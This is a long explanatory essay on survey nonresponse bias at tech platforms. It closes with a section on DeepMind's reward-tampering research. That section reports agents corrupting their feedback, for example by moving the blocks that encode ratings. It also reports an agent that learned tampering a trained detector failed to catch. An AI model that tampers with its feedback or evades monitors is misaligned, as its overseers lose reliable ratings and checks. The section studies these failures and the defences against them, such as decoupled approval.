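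The response model in this example perfectly predicts the average response rate for people with these features, so more data or a larger network wouldn't improve it. It would have to predict separate rates for satisfied and dissatisfied people, but it can't learn those from surveys that most people ignore.

Schnabel and colleagues express the same problem as a formula. If P is the true probability of getting an answer and P̂ is the estimate, the weighted average of Y differs from the true one by

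E[Y(P/P̂ − 1)].

Here P/P̂ is about 1.2 for satisfied people, so the 66% becomes roughly 79%. Dividing by the sum of the weights gives the 80% above. The error disappears if P̂ matches each person's true probability, including the effect of satisfaction.

As with the model of search-engine overviews, testing on more survey answers can't reveal this error. In the example, another batch of survey answers would make a model that predicts 80% satisfaction look accurate and one that correctly predicts 66% look biased. Splitting the test by predicted response rate, as Google and TikTok did, doesn't help, because even in the lowest group the answers come from people who chose to respond.

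A small random sample in which everyone answers would solve the problem. Schnabel and colleagues use such a sample to estimate how the chance of getting a rating depends on the rating:

P(answered | satisfied) = P(satisfied | answered) × P(answered) / P(satisfied).

The ordinary survey supplies the first two quantities on the right, and the random sample supplies the last. Here they give the correct rate, 80% × 2% / 66%, or about 2.4%. If the platform paid 500 randomly chosen people to rate a video and they all did, its estimate of the 66% would have a standard error of about 2 percentage points.

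Schnabel and colleagues tested this on song ratings from Yahoo. They trained on over 300,000 ratings of songs that people had chosen themselves, and their test data came from 5,400 people who had each rated ten randomly chosen songs. The researchers used 5% of the random ratings to estimate the weights. On the rest, weighting reduced the mean squared error from 1.89 to 0.99.

In a second test, 290 people rated coats they had looked at in a simulated online shop and others picked at random. This time the researchers estimated the weights only from recorded features, such as a shopper's age and the type of coat. The error on the random coats still fell, from 1.20 to 1.09, so imperfect weights can help. This test is closer to what Google and TikTok do, but the two tests differ in many ways, so the random sample may not explain the whole difference in their results.

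### Newer systems at Meta and Kuaishou

More recent systems have improved how they ask, but they still get few answers from people who dislike surveys. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a model that predicts how well a video matches a person's interests. Meta surveys randomly chosen viewing sessions, weights the answers to correct for sampling and nonresponse, and trains a small model that takes the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. Videos with high predicted interest get a modest boost.

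In a test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The survey is therefore used both to train the ranking and to evaluate it, which can hide errors that affect both uses. Engagement and retention are independent checks, but Meta introduced the survey because engagement can miss what people care about. Meta describes its weighted data as accurately reflecting real preferences, but also lists "reducing bias in survey sampling and delivery" as future work.

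In *Retentive Relevance*, another team at Meta (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) asked people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They showed the survey at random, whether the person had watched the video, engaged with it or skipped it. Showing it only after people finished a video would have missed most of those who disliked it.

The team collected 63,708 answers to this question in 18 countries and weighted them by estimated response propensity. After weighting, the respondents differed from the target group by less than a tenth of a standard deviation on every trait in the model, including age group, region and past engagement. This comparison can't show whether respondents liked the videos more than nonrespondents with the same traits did.

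*Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a more selective rule at the Chinese video company Kuaishou. The app asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" only after someone has watched for 7 seconds or reached the halfway point. The survey appears on about 0.5% of views, and people answer fewer than 2% of the surveys, which leaves about one answer per 10,000 views. The ranking model learns from the answers continuously.

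Li and colleagues introduced the threshold to reduce bias, reasoning that people need to see enough of a video to judge it. But someone who swipes away after three seconds has usually formed an opinion too. The threshold also gives the ranking model some influence over who gets a survey, because the model chooses the videos, which affect whether people stay.

For example, suppose 700 of 1,000 views pass the threshold and 80% of those viewers are satisfied, compared with 10% of those who leave earlier. The true score is 59%. A new ranking then shows more divisive videos, so only 500 views pass the threshold, but 90% of those viewers are satisfied. The measured score rises from 80% to 90% while the true score falls to 50%.

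There is no direct evidence that this happened at Kuaishou. In a seven-day test, satisfied answers rose by 0.9% in one part of the app and 0.5% in another, and total watch time also rose. But the number of views rose faster than watch time, so people watched slightly less per view. The published results don't include the share of views that passed the threshold, which would help settle the question.

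Other researchers at Kuaishou use surveys mainly to check a ranking based on behaviour. Shao and Yu (2026), in *Uncertainty as Remedy*, give less weight to examples where signals such as likes and watch time leave satisfaction uncertain, and report that the resulting ranking agrees better with questionnaires. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) also infers preferences from many kinds of behaviour and describes survey labels as "sparse and selected".

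### If the platform also learned where to place surveys

All of these platforms place surveys at random or by a fixed rule. A platform could instead train a policy to choose where surveys appear, for the innocent purpose of getting more answers. If people ignore 98% of surveys, showing surveys to those who are likely to answer would produce more data for the same number of interruptions. Google and TikTok already have the response models that such a policy would need.

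In the earlier example of four groups, the people most likely to answer were also the most satisfied. A policy could send every survey to them without using satisfaction scores. This would raise the response rate from 2% to 4% and the measured score from 73% to 80%, although the true score is 65%.

If every group still gets some surveys, the platform can correct the average by weighting each answer by the inverse of the chance of collecting it, which is the chance that the survey appears times the chance that the person answers. But the corrected score may be less precise even though the platform collects more answers. The table compares three ways to place the same 40,000 surveys, assuming the platform knows both chances and doesn't clip the weights.

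| Placement of surveys | Answers | Plain average | Standard error after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers for all four groups | 790 | 73% | 2.5 points |
| 70% to the group most likely to answer, 10% to each of the others | 1,276 | 78% | 3.9 points |
| More surveys for groups that rarely answer, so that each gives equally many answers | 386 | 65% | 2.4 points |

The second policy collects the most answers, but only 16 come from the group that answers least. The third collects half as many answers as equal placement but is slightly more precise. It also sends 60% of the surveys to the quarter of users least willing to answer, which could annoy them enough to stop answering altogether.

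A learned policy would also make the response model less reliable. That model learns from surveys the platform has shown, so it would have little recent data on people the policy avoids surveying. If it underestimated how likely they were to answer, the policy would keep avoiding them and the error could persist. The satisfaction model would then estimate what they like from the answers of people who enjoy surveys, and the recommender would use those estimates to choose their videos.

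## LinkedIn: survey invitations assigned by random rotation

LinkedIn chooses whom to survey by a random rotation that ignores how likely a member is to answer. Duan and colleagues built the system because LinkedIn was running a growing number of surveys and didn't want to send any member too many. Limiting how often people get surveys can itself bias the sample, which makes random invitations harder to arrange.

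Most of these surveys ask how likely someone is to recommend LinkedIn, or one of its features, on a scale from 0 to 10. People who answer 9 or 10 are promoters, those who answer 7 or 8 are passives, and the rest are detractors. The *net promoter score* (NPS) is the percentage of promoters minus the percentage of detractors, and ranges from −100 to 100. With 50% promoters, 30% passives and 20% detractors, the NPS is 30. This is the same as averaging the responses with each promoter counted as 100, each passive as 0 and each detractor as −100, so the covariance formula applies to the NPS too.

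LinkedIn emails two kinds of survey. One asks about LinkedIn as a whole and covers everyone active in the past 180 days. The other, called a "Moment of Truth" survey, asks about a particular product soon after someone has used it, for example to search for people. Members can't get any survey within 30 days of their last one, or the same survey within 90 days.

### How a cool-off period biases a random sample

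Surveying a fixed percentage of eligible members each day leaves a pool made up increasingly of light users. Frequent users are in the daily pool more often, so they tend to get a survey sooner, and the cool-off period then removes them.

For example, suppose 1,000 heavy users visit every day and 10,000 light users visit one day in ten, so a typical day has 1,000 of each. If 80% of heavy users and 50% of light users are satisfied, the true score across daily visits is 65%. Each day, the company surveys 2% of eligible visitors. Everyone surveyed answers and is then ineligible for another survey during a 90-day cool-off.

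On the first day the measured score is 65%, the correct value. After 90 days, only about 160 of the heavy users are still eligible, compared with about 835 of the day's light users, and the score has fallen to 55%. It then recovers to around 59% as the first people surveyed become eligible again. A manager would see a sharp decline and a partial recovery, although nobody's opinion had changed.

Dropping the cool-off would create other problems. *Meeting effectiveness and inclusiveness* (2023), a study of surveys about remote meetings, found that high ratings became more common and response rates fell as a survey ran for longer. The researchers suspected that tired users were clicking through it. Among people who had seen the survey a similar number of times, perfect ratings were 1.6% less common once seven days had passed since the previous survey. Excluding people who finished the two questions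 in under four seconds lowered the share of perfect ratings by 14 percentage points. A cool-off may therefore make the answers more accurate as well as annoying people less.

### Fixed buckets that take turns

LinkedIn keeps the cool-off but fixes each member's turn in advance. It uses a hash function to turn each member's ID into a random-looking number between 0 and 100. Each member's number stays the same and is unrelated to how that person uses LinkedIn. LinkedIn then divides the range of numbers into far more than 90 equal buckets.

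Duan and colleagues arrange the buckets in a circle. On a given day, one bucket gets the general survey and a block of others is open to Moment of Truth surveys. A cool-off block of at least 30 buckets follows each. The next day, all the roles move by one bucket. With 180 buckets, for example, a member would get the general survey on one day and no surveys for the next 30. The member would then be eligible for Moment of Truth surveys for 119 days, and get no surveys for another 30 days before the next general survey.

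Each bucket is a random cross-section of LinkedIn's members, so heavy users no longer use up their eligibility faster than light users, and successive days' samples are comparable. A product team can't arrange for the general survey to arrive after a good experience, because the date depends only on the member's ID. But the schedule is predictable, so software that could read it might give members better service just before their turn. To prevent this, LinkedIn would need to keep the schedule away from the products the survey measures.

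*HaTS* (Müller and Sedley, 2014) describes a similar, earlier method at Google, which splits a product's users at random into weekly buckets. Nobody gets another invitation for 12 weeks, so at most about 8% of users can get one in any week. Google randomises by user instead of by page view so that frequent visitors don't dominate the sample. It usually asks about satisfaction on a seven-point scale and adds the net promoter question only when needed, partly because of doubts about that question's reliability.

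LinkedIn also rotates surveys inside its app, with a new bucket of members each week. This rotation samples members less evenly than the email one, because they see the survey only if they open the app during their week. Someone who opens the app every day is certain to see it, but someone who opens it on one day in ten has only a 52% chance.

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019) show in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing* that a short test can overrepresent heavy users. In their example, a website has 100 users who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of days. A one-day test would include about 150 people, two-thirds of them heavy users. The bias is usually inversely proportional to the length of the test, so doubling the length only halves it.

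They therefore extrapolate from the available days to a much longer test. In the same example, heavy users make up 66.7% of the people seen in one day and 57.1% of those seen in two. Their formula multiplies the two-day figure by two and subtracts the one-day figure, which gives 47.6%, much closer to the true 50%. When they have more days of data, they leave out one day at a time and average the results to reduce random error.

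The weekly rotation also lets LinkedIn measure how the survey itself affects members' behaviour, because members whose turn it is and members whose turn it isn't form two random groups. Duan and colleagues found that surveys caused short-term drops in business metrics, perhaps because the surveys pushed other content down the page. With a long enough cool-off, the drops disappeared over the medium and long term.

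### Surveys triggered by an action

LinkedIn can't schedule Moment of Truth surveys in the same way, because it doesn't know when someone will run a search or comment on a post, and a single day's bucket might include too few people who do. It therefore draws people for these surveys from a large block of buckets, but it still has to choose among those who trigger a survey.

Suppose LinkedIn surveyed a randomly chosen share r of the people who triggered a survey each day. On each day that someone triggered it, they would have a 1 − r chance of not being chosen. Over n such days, the chance of never being chosen would be (1 − r)^n, so

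P(chosen at least once) = 1 − (1 − r)^n.

With r at 1%, someone who triggers the survey on one day a month has a 1% chance of getting it, and someone who triggers it on 20 days has an 18% chance. As with Kapa's survey, a score meant to represent users would give too much weight to frequent ones.

At the end of the month, LinkedIn could in principle look up each person's n and use inverse propensity weighting. The occasional user's answer would then count about 18 times as much as the frequent user's. Duan and colleagues considered it too costly to study every member's pattern of use, and the unequal weights would also make the score less precise.

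LinkedIn instead samples people only the first time they trigger a survey in a month, so everyone who triggers it at least once has the same chance r of being sampled, however often they trigger it. This works well for a per-user score but not for a per-search score, since a person who runs a hundred searches still counts only once.

The drawback is that most of the surveys go out early in the month. Suppose 1,000 people search every day and another 1,000 search on a tenth of days. On the first of the month, all the frequent searchers and about 100 of the occasional ones make their first search of the month. On the second, only about 90 people do, all of them occasional searchers. Over the whole month, 56% of these first searches happen on the first day.

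An outage or major news story on that day could therefore distort the whole month's score. Duan and colleagues reply that LinkedIn can leave out the affected days. But in this example, leaving out the first day would remove every frequent searcher and bring back the bias the method was meant to prevent. LinkedIn could spread the surveys more evenly by starting each member's month on a different, randomly chosen date.

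The product can still influence who triggers a survey. If a redesigned search page made some people give up before searching, they would not be eligible for the search survey. Kuaishou's viewing threshold is similar, because the ranking model affects who watches long enough to be asked.

Some people qualify for two surveys on the same day but can receive only one. LinkedIn chooses at random, favouring the survey with fewer candidates. If it has selected 900 people for survey A and 100 for survey B, someone selected for both has a 90% chance of getting B. Survey A then loses most of the people who used both products, so LinkedIn gives each one who remains ten times the weight of a person selected only for A.

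### Comparing the old and new apps

Random invitations don't control who answers. Duan and colleagues faced this problem when LinkedIn replaced its main mobile app in November 2015 and wanted to know which version members preferred. LinkedIn couldn't randomly assign people to the two versions because the app stores controlled the release and people could choose not to upgrade. A year later, about 5% were still using the old app.

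LinkedIn therefore surveyed users of the old app before the launch and users of the new one afterwards, each group for 30 days. It collected between 2,000 and 4,000 responses in each country of interest. To make the groups comparable, it tried to estimate what everyone who had used the app in the previous six months would think of each version.

Only about 0.6% of people responded. In the US, the response rate was 0.96% among members actively looking for a job and 0.16% among other members. Active job seekers also gave LinkedIn a net promoter score 22.1 points higher than the others did.

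If the overall response rate in the US was also 0.6%, then active job seekers made up about 55% of the people invited but 88% of the respondents. Multiplying this 33-point difference by the 22.1-point gap gives a rough estimate that the score would be about 7 points too high.

LinkedIn corrected the scores by *weighting to known population shares*, also called poststratification. It calculated a separate score for each combination of job-seeking status and activity level, then averaged these scores, weighting each by the number of app users in the group. It also tried a regression model that predicts the chance that each kind of member is a promoter or a detractor. The model can make estimates even for groups with few or no answers.

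| Country | Change in NPS from weighting | Change in NPS from the regression model |
|---|---|---|
| US | −6.5 | −6.4 |
| Germany | −10.9 | −11.5 |
| India | −0.6 | −2.3 |

The US correction is close to the rough estimate of 7 points. The two methods also agree within the margins of error, but this isn't strong evidence that either is right, because they rely on nearly the same traits.

LinkedIn chose the two traits by searching more than 20 candidates for the pair that changed the score most. This could exaggerate the correction, since some pairs will produce large changes by chance. Duan and colleagues respond that the search picked the same traits for both apps and for almost every country. That makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that the traits account for all the bias.

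The correction affects the comparison between the apps only to the extent that it is larger for one app than for the other. If both scores were 7 points too high, the difference between them would be right without any correction. Duan and colleagues don't report which app scored higher.

### When weighting misses the bias or adds to it

Like the response weights at Google and TikTok, weighting to population shares assumes that people with the same traits feel the same whether or not they answer. In *How many federal employees are not satisfied?*, Auerbach (2025) questions this assumption for an annual survey of more than 1.7 million US government employees. In 2022, a third of them responded, and 31% of the respondents were not satisfied with their organisation. Weighting by agency, age, sex, location and other traits raised the figure to 34%. Auerbach estimates the true figure at about 20%.

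His evidence is that the share of dissatisfied respondents fell during the six-week survey, from nearly 35% on the first day to about 27% by the end. This would happen if 20% of all employees were dissatisfied and answered at about twice the daily rate of the others. By the end, about half of the dissatisfied employees would have answered, compared with less than 30% of the satisfied ones, so dissatisfied employees would make up a smaller share of those left to respond.

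The estimate depends on dissatisfied employees being about twice as likely to answer as satisfied ones throughout. If satisfied employees responded better to late reminders, for example, the same decline could appear even if the true figure were higher. Auerbach considers a steady ratio the simplest explanation and found the same pattern in 2018 and 2023.

This method wouldn't help LinkedIn much, because it works only if enough people answer to change the mix of people who haven't. If 20% of members were dissatisfied, and 1% of them answered compared with 0.5% of other members, the overall response rate would be 0.6%. The dissatisfied share of new answers would fall by only about a tenth of a percentage point during the survey.

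Weighting can also make a good estimate worse if satisfaction affects the traits used for the weights. In Auerbach's hypothetical example, 50% of all employees and 47% of respondents are dissatisfied, so the unweighted estimate is off by only 3 points. Supervisors make up half of all employees but 90% of respondents. Among those who respond, 50% of supervisors and 20% of other employees are dissatisfied, so weighting the two groups equally gives an estimate of 35%, which is off by 15 points.

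The weights fail because satisfied people are more likely to become supervisors, and because dissatisfied supervisors answer much more often than satisfied ones, while the opposite is true of other employees. The traits LinkedIn uses could have a similar problem. People who like LinkedIn may use it more and be more willing to look for jobs there, so activity and job seeking could partly result from satisfaction. LinkedIn's correction may still have made its scores more accurate, but a large change in the score doesn't prove that it did.

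Duan and colleagues acknowledge that "we do not know how much bias is left". They say that finding out would usually require another way of reaching the people who didn't respond.

For customer service, a company could instead estimate satisfaction from the conversations. In *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings*, Hong and Potteiger (2026) used a language model to score 8,880 support sessions at a consumer-goods company, of which 537 had a customer rating. They report an average of 3.62 out of 5 for sessions with a rating and 2.91 for all sessions.

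That large gap isn't a reliable measure of nonresponse bias. The model's scores correlated at 0.65 with customers' own ratings, which doesn't show that a given score means the same thing in both. Most of the ratings also came from a survey inside the chat, while the full set includes telephone calls, so some of the gap may reflect differences between chats and calls. Hong and Potteiger work for Dimension Labs, whose platform produced the scores, which is another reason for caution.

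### Satisfaction surveys in A/B tests

Duan and colleagues suggest that LinkedIn could have compared the apps easily if it had been able to assign the versions to users at random. Even then, different kinds of users might have answered the survey in each version. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric*, by Yildiz, Safyan and Harper, examines this problem.

Suppose a company randomly assigns 10,000 people to the old version of a product and 10,000 to the new one. In each group, half are frequent users, 84% of whom are satisfied, and half are occasional users, 48% of whom are satisfied. The new version doesn't change anyone's satisfaction, but it makes the survey easier for frequent users to notice.

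| Version | Frequent users who answer | Occasional users who answer | True score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 450 (9%) | 450 (9%) | 66% | 66% |
| New | 1,050 (21%) | 450 (9%) | 66% | 73% |

The new version appears to raise satisfaction by 7 points.

Yildiz and colleagues give formulas for the effect on all users and the effect on respondents. If Y(1) is a person's satisfaction with the new version and Y(0) is the same person's satisfaction with the old one, these are

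effect on all users = E[Y(1) − Y(0)]

effect on respondents = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | assigned to the new version and answered].

In the example, both effects are zero. If the new version instead raised satisfaction among frequent users from 84% to 94%, the effect would be 5 points on all users and 7 points on respondents, because frequent users are 70% of the new version's respondents. The plain comparison would show a difference of 14 points.

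To estimate the effect on all users, the company can correct each version's score separately and subtract one from the other. This works only if everyone has some chance of answering and, among people with the same recorded traits, whether they answer is unrelated to how satisfied they are. In the example, the company only needs to give frequent and occasional users equal weight in each version.

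Estimating the effect on respondents requires less, because the company already has their opinions of the new version and only needs to estimate what they would have thought of the old one. It can do this using the answers of people with the same traits who were surveyed about the old version. The method assumes that, among people with the same traits, satisfaction with the old version is unrelated to whether they would answer under either version. It also assumes that people with those traits have some chance of answering under each version.

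Yildiz and colleagues tested several corrections in 5,000 simulated experiments, each with 10,000 users. The new version had no effect on satisfaction, but 15% of its users answered the survey, compared with 9% for the old version. One trait made people happier and, in the new version only, more likely to answer. Comparing the answers without any correction showed a false gain of about 7 points.

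The table shows the root mean squared error of the main corrections, a measure that gives large errors extra weight. In the columns marked "distorted", the analyst sees only altered versions of the traits that affect satisfaction and whether people answer. Outcome regression predicts satisfaction from people's traits, while the two balancing methods weight people so that the groups have similar traits.

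| Method | All users | All users, distorted | Respondents | Respondents, distorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain comparison | 7.6 points | 7.6 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Outcome regression | 9.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 | 12.6 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 7.9 | 8.1 | 3.2 | 76 |
| Adversarial balancing | 3.9 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| Entropy balancing | not tested | not tested | 2.7 | 3.5 |

For all users, outcome regression almost eliminated the bias when the analyst saw the true traits. Its median error was 6.1 points, slightly smaller than the plain comparison's 7.1. But its results varied widely between experiments, and occasional large misses made its figure in the table the worse of the two. For respondents, inverse propensity weighting worked well until the traits were distorted. A few extreme weights then produced enormous errors. An ordinary regression that controlled for the traits, not shown in the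 table, did nearly as well as entropy balancing.

The simulation favours the corrections in one respect, because the recorded traits include every cause of the bias or an altered version of it. In a real test, annoyance with the new version might affect whether people answer but not appear in the data.

A company can avoid assumptions about traits by calculating a range of possible effects. The economist Lee's method gives this range for people who would answer under either version. It assumes the new version affects answering in only one direction, for example by making nobody less likely to answer. In the first example above, 900 of the new version's 1,500 respondents would then also have answered under the old one, but the company can't tell which 900. Between 55% and 100% of them could be satisfied, so the effect could be anywhere from −11 to +34 points.

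This range is too wide to be of much use, and it may also be wrong. According to *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022), the assumption behind it is unlikely to hold when people have several reasons for not answering. For example, a new version might encourage grateful users to respond while discouraging busy ones.

Sometimes the two groups differ even in who receives the survey. In *The Effectiveness of Digital Interventions on COVID-19 Attitudes and Beliefs*, Athey, Grabarz and colleagues (2022) analysed 819 randomised experiments with health advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The platform didn't survey people who were assigned to see an advertisement but scrolled past it. The control group had no advertisement to scroll past, so the platform couldn't exclude the same kind of people from it.

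On average, the advertisements raised the share of favourable answers by 0.55 percentage points, from a baseline of 55.7%. A small difference in who gets the survey could produce an effect of this size. If a tenth of the treatment group scrolled past, and their share of favourable answers would have been 5.5 points lower than everyone else's, excluding them would raise the group's measured share by 0.55 points even if the advertisements did nothing.

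Athey and colleagues found that the two groups were similar on several recorded traits, and they adjusted for age, sex and how likely people were to click on and complete the survey. The effects varied by question. Knowledge of how to get vaccinated rose by 1.23 points, while willingness to be vaccinated did not clearly change. This variation counts against a bias that affects every answer equally, but people who stop to look at health advertisements may already be better informed.

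The platform could remove this difference by also surveying people who scrolled past. The measured effect would be smaller, because the survey would include people who never really saw the advertisement, but the two groups would again be comparable before anyone decided whether to answer.

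## DeepMind's tampering experiments: separating the action from the question

LinkedIn's rotation stops a product from choosing who gets a survey, but the product can still influence what people answer. In 2020, DeepMind researchers studied that problem for systems that learn from feedback. Their running example is the personal assistant described earlier, which trains on its user's ratings and can raise them by making the user dependent on addictive games.

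Kumar and colleagues suggest that the assistant could also persuade its user that the services it can easily automate are the most important, or that sources likely to criticise it can't be trusted. It could even affect the survey by accident. For example, magnifying the user's screen may make parts of the survey harder to notice.

### Corrupt-feedback decision processes

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a *Markov decision process*. At each time step t, the world is in a state S_t and the learning system, or *agent*, takes an action A_t. The agent then receives a reward r(S_t, A_t). The next state, S_{t+1}, depends on the current state, the action and possibly chance. In the standard model, the reward always reaches the agent unaltered.

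The *corrupt-feedback* version drops this assumption. The agent submits a query K_t, which specifies what it is asking about, and the user's true feedback is

D_{t+1} = δ(S_t, K_t).

The agent sees only the observed feedback,

D̃_{t+1} = c(S_{t+1}, K_t, D_{t+1}),

where c is the *corruption function*. It depends on the new state because the agent's action may have changed the user's mood, or the survey itself, before the answer arrives. The designers choose δ, the kind of feedback the user gives, but they can't choose how the world might corrupt it. They judge the agent by its total true reward, which it never observes directly.

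Suppose the assistant books a train ticket and then tells a good joke. The query asks about the booking, which the user would rate 3 stars on reflection. The joke has cheered the user up, so the assistant sees 4 stars. The measured score includes that 4 in its average, where a true score would include the 3.

### Two kinds of reward tampering

An agent can tamper with its reward program or with that program's inputs. Everitt and colleagues illustrate both with a grid in which an agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Each diamond in the goal area earns a point, and each rock loses one.

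In one version of the grid, the agent can step on squares that change the reward program. It gets the highest observed reward by making rocks valuable too and then collecting everything. In another version, the program receives a view of only the squares near the agent, and the agent can add fake diamonds to that view, like taping pictures to a camera lens. The program still counts the diamonds in its view correctly, but the total includes the fake ones.

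People often train the reward program on their own feedback. Everitt and colleagues count interference with that feedback as tampering with the program, because it changes what the program learns to reward. For example, an agent might avoid a user who would have corrected its reward program.

Selective asking can therefore fall into either category. It corrupts the program's inputs if the reward is the average survey answer, and the program itself if the answers train a satisfaction model whose predictions are the reward. Damage to the program can last longer. Once the company starts asking at random, the timing no longer biases new averages, but the satisfaction model keeps its errors until someone retrains it.

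A language model can also distort its training without aiming for a higher reward. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes how training on human preferences can reinforce unwanted behaviour, such as promoting a brand, when that behaviour tends to accompany better answers. People who choose the better answer then also choose the promotion. This doesn't require the model to detect that it is being trained, and the paper distinguishes it from reward tampering.

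Everitt and colleagues also describe ways to remove the incentive to tamper. An agent can judge its plans by its present reward program, so it gains nothing by changing the program later. Or it can use the reward program that the user's feedback would have produced if a fixed, harmless policy had been acting instead. For surveys, the second method would mean training the satisfaction model on the answers that a random asking rule would have collected. The agent would have to predict those answers accurately, so it is probably easier for the company to ask at random.

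### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a different solution, which changes what the agent asks the user about. It uses *approval*, a number for how desirable the user judges an action to be, given its long-term consequences. Because the user has already considered those consequences, the agent can learn to choose the action with the highest approval at each step without planning ahead.

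A cautious agent could describe each action to the user and wait for a rating before doing anything. No action could then corrupt its own rating, but the user would have to approve every step in real time. Decoupled approval gets a similar benefit without the wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one, a, asks the user to rate the other, k, and learns only from that rating.

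In the policy-gradient version, the policy π has adjustable parameters θ, and π(k | s) is the probability that it picks k in state s. After each answer d̃, the agent updates the parameters:

θ_new = θ + α d̃ ∇log π(k | s).

Here α sets the size of the step, and ∇log π(k | s) is the direction that makes k more likely. A high rating moves the policy further towards k than a low rating does.

Now suppose that the action taken shifts the rating by an amount c, which may depend on the action but not on the question. The observed rating is then δ(s, k) + c, and the average update is proportional to

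E[(δ(s, k) + c) ∇log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) ∇log π(k | s)] + E[c] E[∇log π(k | s)].

The last term splits into two factors because the agent chose a, which determines c, independently of k. The second factor is zero:

E[∇log π(k | s)] = Σ π(k | s) × ∇π(k | s) / π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0,

where the sums cover all possible queries. The corruption therefore disappears from the average update, which is the same as it would be with honest ratings. In ordinary learning, k and a are the same action, so the term doesn't split and the corruption remains.

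Suppose an agent can either do useful work, which the user rates 1, or press a button that has no value in itself but adds 10 to the next rating. In the table, the agent presses the button half the time.

| | Useful work | Pressing the button |
|---|---|---|
| True approval | 1 | 0 |
| Average rating in ordinary learning | 1 | 10 |
| Average rating in decoupled learning | 6 | 5 |

In ordinary learning, pressing the button averages 9 points more than useful work. In decoupled learning, half the questions about each action come just after the agent has pressed the button. This raises the average for both actions by 5 points, so useful work stays 1 point ahead.

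The result concerns average ratings, and individual ratings become much noisier. With honest ratings, one question about each action would reveal the 1-point difference. Here the button randomly adds 0 or 10, so the agent would need about 200 questions about each action before the difference was twice its standard error. The proof also doesn't guarantee that a neural network will end up with the best policy, but neither does honest feedback.

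### When the policy changes during training

Drawing a and k independently at each step isn't always enough, because both come from a policy that changes as it learns. Suppose the agent presses the button 90% of the time in the first 50 steps and 10% of the time in the next 50. It also asks about pressing the button at those same rates.

| Stage of training | Questions about work | Average rating | Questions about the button | Average rating |
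|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 50 steps | 5 | 10 | 45 | 9 |
| Next 50 steps | 45 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| All 100 steps | 50 | 2.8 | 50 | 8.2 |

Work gets the higher average in each stage, but the button gets the higher average overall, because most questions about the button came when the agent was pressing it. The same thing can happen in a product survey if a company moves users to a new version during a month when everyone is in a better mood. The pooled ratings will then favour the new version.

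Uesato and colleagues found this problem in *Q-learning*, a method in which the agent keeps a running estimate of each action's value. They solved it with a form of inverse propensity weighting, making larger updates after questions the agent was unlikely to ask. These weights would give the two stages in the table equal influence, so work would average 6 and the button 5. The policy-gradient method has these weights built in, since ∇log π equals ∇π divided by π.

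The researchers tested the correction on essentially the same button problem, running each method from 100 different starting points. They counted a run as successful if the agent's estimates favoured the right action on more than 80% of steps. Decoupled Q-learning succeeded in 98% of runs with the correction and 15% without it, while ordinary Q-learning from approval never succeeded.

### The REALab experiment

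REALab, the platform that Kumar and colleagues built, simulates a three-dimensional world in which the distance between two blocks represents the latest feedback rating. The agent can push the blocks or carry them away, which changes the rating it reads. Moving one block corrupts a single rating, and moving the other corrupts every rating that follows.

Uesato and colleagues' main task takes place in a large room containing small apples, each worth 1 point. If the agent stands on a sensor, a door opens to another room with a large apple worth 10. Collecting the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to gather the small ones first, and the agent can do all of this without touching the blocks.

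The approval came from a neural network rather than from people. The network had been trained on the task with direct access to the true rewards, and was not designed to penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. This definition ignores intent, so accidentally bumping into a block can count.

The table gives the results once training had settled. The return is the average total of true rewards in an episode.

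| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Approval Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning, uncorrected | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval Q-learning, corrected | 12% | 11.9 |
| Learning directly from true rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

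The standard agent moved the blocks and mostly ignored the apples. The decoupled policy-gradient agent tampered no more often than an agent that learned directly from true rewards and so had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. The decoupled agent's remaining tampering (6%) was therefore probably accidental.

However, most of the improvement came before decoupling, when switching from standard learning to approval reduced tampering from 78% to 18%. An approval agent doesn't plan ahead, so it has no incentive to cross the room to reach the blocks. It gathered apples normally but moved a block when its route passed one. It also received more informative feedback than the standard agent, because the approval network could already do the task. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages.

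Decoupling then reduced tampering from 18% to 6%. The researchers trained each of these agents only twice, but tampering rates varied by less than 3 points between runs, so the drop is unlikely to be chance. The rise in return from 13.4 to 13.7 could easily be chance, since returns varied by up to a point.

Decoupling made no difference to the policy-gradient agents in a second REALab task, where both versions tampered in 1% of episodes. The approval network in this task had learned to penalise tampering, which may have been enough to deter it without decoupling. In 1,000 small, randomly generated problems without that protection, the decoupled agent earned at least 80% of the approver's return in every case, while the ordinary approval agent did so in 35%.

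### The tampering detector

A company might prefer to catch tampering and penalise it. Uesato and colleagues tried this by training a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples. When they tested the network on a standard agent it hadn't seen before, it caught every episode with tampering.

The researchers then trained a new agent with the detector in place. The agent lost reward when the detector found signs of tampering, and the episode ended if the detector estimated the probability of tampering at above 50%. Eventually the agent learned a form of tampering that the detector didn't recognise. It tampered in 84% of episodes, and in 46% of episodes it did so without the detector stopping it. Its return was only 1.2.

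The detector passed its first test because that agent hadn't learned to avoid it. Survey monitoring could fail in the same way. If a company penalises a system whenever a model flags its pattern of surveys as suspicious, training will favour any forms of selective asking that the model misses. Uesato and colleagues suggest using a detector to decide whether to release a system, and combining any penalty with a method such as decoupled approval, so that undetected tampering earns no reward.

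### What the proof covers in a survey

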